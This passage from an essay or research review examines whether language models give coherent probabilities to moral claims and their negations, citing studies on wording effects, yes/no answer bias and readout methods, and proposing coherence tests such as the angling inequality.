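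The average total was 0.46 for four small open models, 0.92 for American commercial models and 1.16 for Chinese ones. An average close to the coherent total of 1, like the American one, can hide errors that cancel out. In the robbery case, the American models agreed with "should" 40 percent of the time and with "should not" only 2 percent, a total of 0.42. In medical dilemmas, the commercial models agreed with "should" 41 percent of the time and with "should not" 93 percent, a total of 1.34.

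The two statements aren't strict negations of each other, because it would be right to reject both if robbing the store were permissible but not required. A total below 1 could therefore be coherent. But when people read 198 of the responses, they found only one that took this view. The view also can't explain a total above 1, because nobody can coherently hold that the repairman both should and should not rob the store.

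A forced choice is also an unreliable guide to a model's position. Models had to answer before giving their reasoning, and in 13 percent of the responses that people read, the reasoning contradicted the answer. Most of these contradictions came from the small open models. Setting the temperature to 0 to remove randomness didn't reduce the effect of the wording, but reasoning seemed to help. The largest swing between wordings averaged 0.47 for Grok 4.1 without reasoning and 0.20 with it.

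*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) varies what happens if nobody acts, using 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the question is whether you will have your friend do it, and in the second, it is whether you will stop your friend. If you answer "no" to both, the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second.

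Gemma-3-12B answered "no" to both versions in 55 percent of pairs, GPT-4o-mini in 45 percent and Llama-3.1-70B in 11 percent. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 6 percent, but it answered "yes" to both in 23 percent. Models answered "no" to both less often when prompts told them to consider moral principles first, though sometimes because they answered "yes" to both more often.

Answering "no" to both questions isn't necessarily incoherent. Someone may think it wrong to order the deer's death and also wrong to interfere with a friend who has decided on it. Many moral philosophers distinguish between doing harm and allowing it, so these results are weaker evidence of incoherence than probabilities for a claim and its negation that don't add up to one.

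The wording effect that Cheung and colleagues found is easier to interpret because the physical action stayed the same. Every model they tested except GPT-4o tended to answer "no".

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked for contradictions in longer answers. They told three small open models to reason as a deontologist, a utilitarian or a virtue ethicist, asked each about three variants of a scenario, and translated the answers into a logic of obligation and permission. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78 percent, depending on the scenario and the ethical theory. But the variants raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the differences may have been justified. The translation may also have introduced errors.

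These studies compare two versions of a question. None of them checks whether a model's probabilities for several connected moral claims, such as the premise, conditional and conclusion of the angling argument, are jointly coherent.

### What makes a model answer "no"

A model that answers "no" is at once rejecting a proposition, producing a particular word, and picking the option in a particular position. Huang (2026) separated these three in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 1.35 million trials with 20 moral dilemmas and ten recent models. He asked the models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. He also changed the order of "yes" and "no" in the prompt, and replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B.

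Approval and opposition are roughly opposites, so the probabilities of "yes" to the two questions should sum to about 1. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the sum was 0.09 when the prompt listed "yes" first and 0.51 when it listed "no" first. Most of the bias was toward the word "no", and the rest was toward whichever answer was listed second. With neutral labels, the model had no clear preference for accepting or rejecting the statement.

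GPT-5.6-Luna had the opposite problem. When it answered "yes" or "no", its probabilities of affirming two opposite statements summed to 0.92, close to the coherent total of 1. With A and B as the answers, and with label and position balanced, the sum was about 1.42. Presumably a bias against the word "yes" had offset a bias toward affirming whatever the question proposed in the first format. Passing the first test in one format is therefore weak evidence of coherence.

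These biases had the most effect when a model was nearly undecided. Huang describes this with the formula

probability of choosing a course of action = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(stance ± pull) ÷ s))

The stance runs from −1 to 1 and comes from separate numerical ratings. The pull is added to the stance when the bias favors the action and subtracted when the bias opposes the action. The parameter s controls how gradually the answer changes. If the pull and s are both 0.2, a model with a stance of 0 chooses the action with a probability of 0.73 in one wording and 0.27 in the other. With a stance of 0.8, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95.

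A model can therefore appear unbiased because it is decided on most of the dilemmas. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three of 18, and the formula implies it had large pulls that rarely affected its answers. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 and still showed little bias, so its stability didn't come from being decided.

Reasoning weakened the biases in some models but didn't remove them all. For Sonnet 4.5, it raised the total of 0.09 to 0.79. For Luna, the preference for affirming statements fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at the highest reasoning setting, while the total with "yes" and "no" hardly changed.

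Huang also let the models explain in their own words what they would do. Two other models classified these decisions and agreed on 99.3 percent of them. The classifications correlated at about 0.87 with the numerical ratings, so most of these models did have fairly stable moral leanings that a single yes-or-no question could hide.

### Telling the explanations apart

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that reported probabilities can be incoherent either because the model's beliefs are incoherent or because the method of reading them distorts coherent beliefs. If we add pooling and chance as possible causes, there are four explanations to compare.

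| Explanation | Total for a claim and its negation | What should bring it close to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that follow the prompt | Can be above 1 on some topics and below 1 on others | The same strong clue about the author before both questions |
| Bias towards an answer word | On the same side of 1 for every topic | Balanced neutral labels instead of "yes" and "no" |
| Noise | 1 on average | Averaging over repeats and rewordings |
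| Faulty readout | Depends on the readout | A better readout |

Noise explains part of the incoherence in Potash's results, but very little in those of Li and colleagues. The way probabilities are read out clearly matters too. Qwen's first-token totals averaged 0.74 and its stated totals averaged 1.05, although the questions differed only in the instruction on how to answer. The discarded tokens don't explain the result, which hardly changed when Li and colleagues kept only questions where "yes" and "no" together had a probability of at least 0.8.

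Data on human disagreement seem at first to support the idea that the weights depend on the prompt, since such weights can cause incoherence only where authors differ. On the sentence items, Qwen's first-token errors were larger where 100 human annotators had disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.45. For Jev the correlation was only 0.08. Lee and colleagues found a pattern like Qwen's in moral scenarios. They had a language model answer as a follower of each of five ethical theories, and kept scenarios in which the theories led to opposite choices. Across eight models, the rate of double "no" answers averaged about 30 percent in these scenarios and 12 percent in a sample of the rest.

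But a bias towards "no" would produce the same pattern. Suppose it divides the odds of every "yes" by 3. If a model would otherwise give a claim and its negation 0.5 each, both fall to 0.25 and the total is 0.5. If it would otherwise give them 0.99 and 0.01, the total falls only to 0.97. Models are probably less decided where people disagree, so the bias would lower the total most on those questions. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare questions on which the model is equally undecided but people disagree to different degrees.

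The direction of the errors is more useful, because Elkins and Chun's totals of 0.42 for robbery and 1.34 for medical dilemmas can't both come from one general bias towards "disagree". They could come from weights that change with the prompt, or from biases that vary with the topic. The two figures also come from slightly different groups of models.

Luna's total of 1.42 has more than one possible explanation too. Huang found the same preference for affirming statements with several sets of labels, so a preference for a particular word can't explain it. The model may tend to agree with whatever statement it is given. But if people who write a statement usually believe it, a pool whose weights depend on the prompt would also affirm both a statement and its opposite. Huang's experiment doesn't vary the clues about the statement's author, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

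Researchers can partly correct for all of these biases by averaging the probability of "yes" to a claim with the probability of "no" to its opposite. In the earlier example of strict and lenient authors, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.69 for "wrong" and 0.59 for "permissible", so "no" to "permissible" had a probability of 0.41. The average of 0.69 and 0.41 is 0.55, which matches the pool with fixed equal weights because the two questions shifted the weights equally far in opposite directions. For Qwen, "The label is entailment" averaged 0.11 and its negation 0.42, so the corrected figure is about 0.35. The correction forces every claim and its negation to sum to 1, so the first test is useless on corrected probabilities.

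The angling inequality is a better test, because a uniform bias towards "no" can't make a coherent model violate it. Suppose a coherent model gives the premise and the conditional probabilities of 0.8 each, and gives the conclusion 0.6, the lowest value coherence allows. If a bias halves all the odds, the first two probabilities fall to 2/3, which lowers the minimum for the conclusion to 1/3. The conclusion's probability falls only to 0.43, so the inequality still holds. The same is true for any coherent starting values and any such bias, because the minimum always falls enough to keep the conclusion's probability at or above it. Weights that depend on the prompt can violate the inequality, as they did with 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3.

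A bias towards "yes" can also make the inequality fail. Doubling the odds in the example gives 0.89, 0.89 and 0.75, but the conclusion would need at least 0.78. Researchers should therefore first add up the probabilities of each claim and its negation. If every total is below 1 and the inequality still fails by more than noise could cause, a uniform bias towards an answer word can't be the whole explanation.
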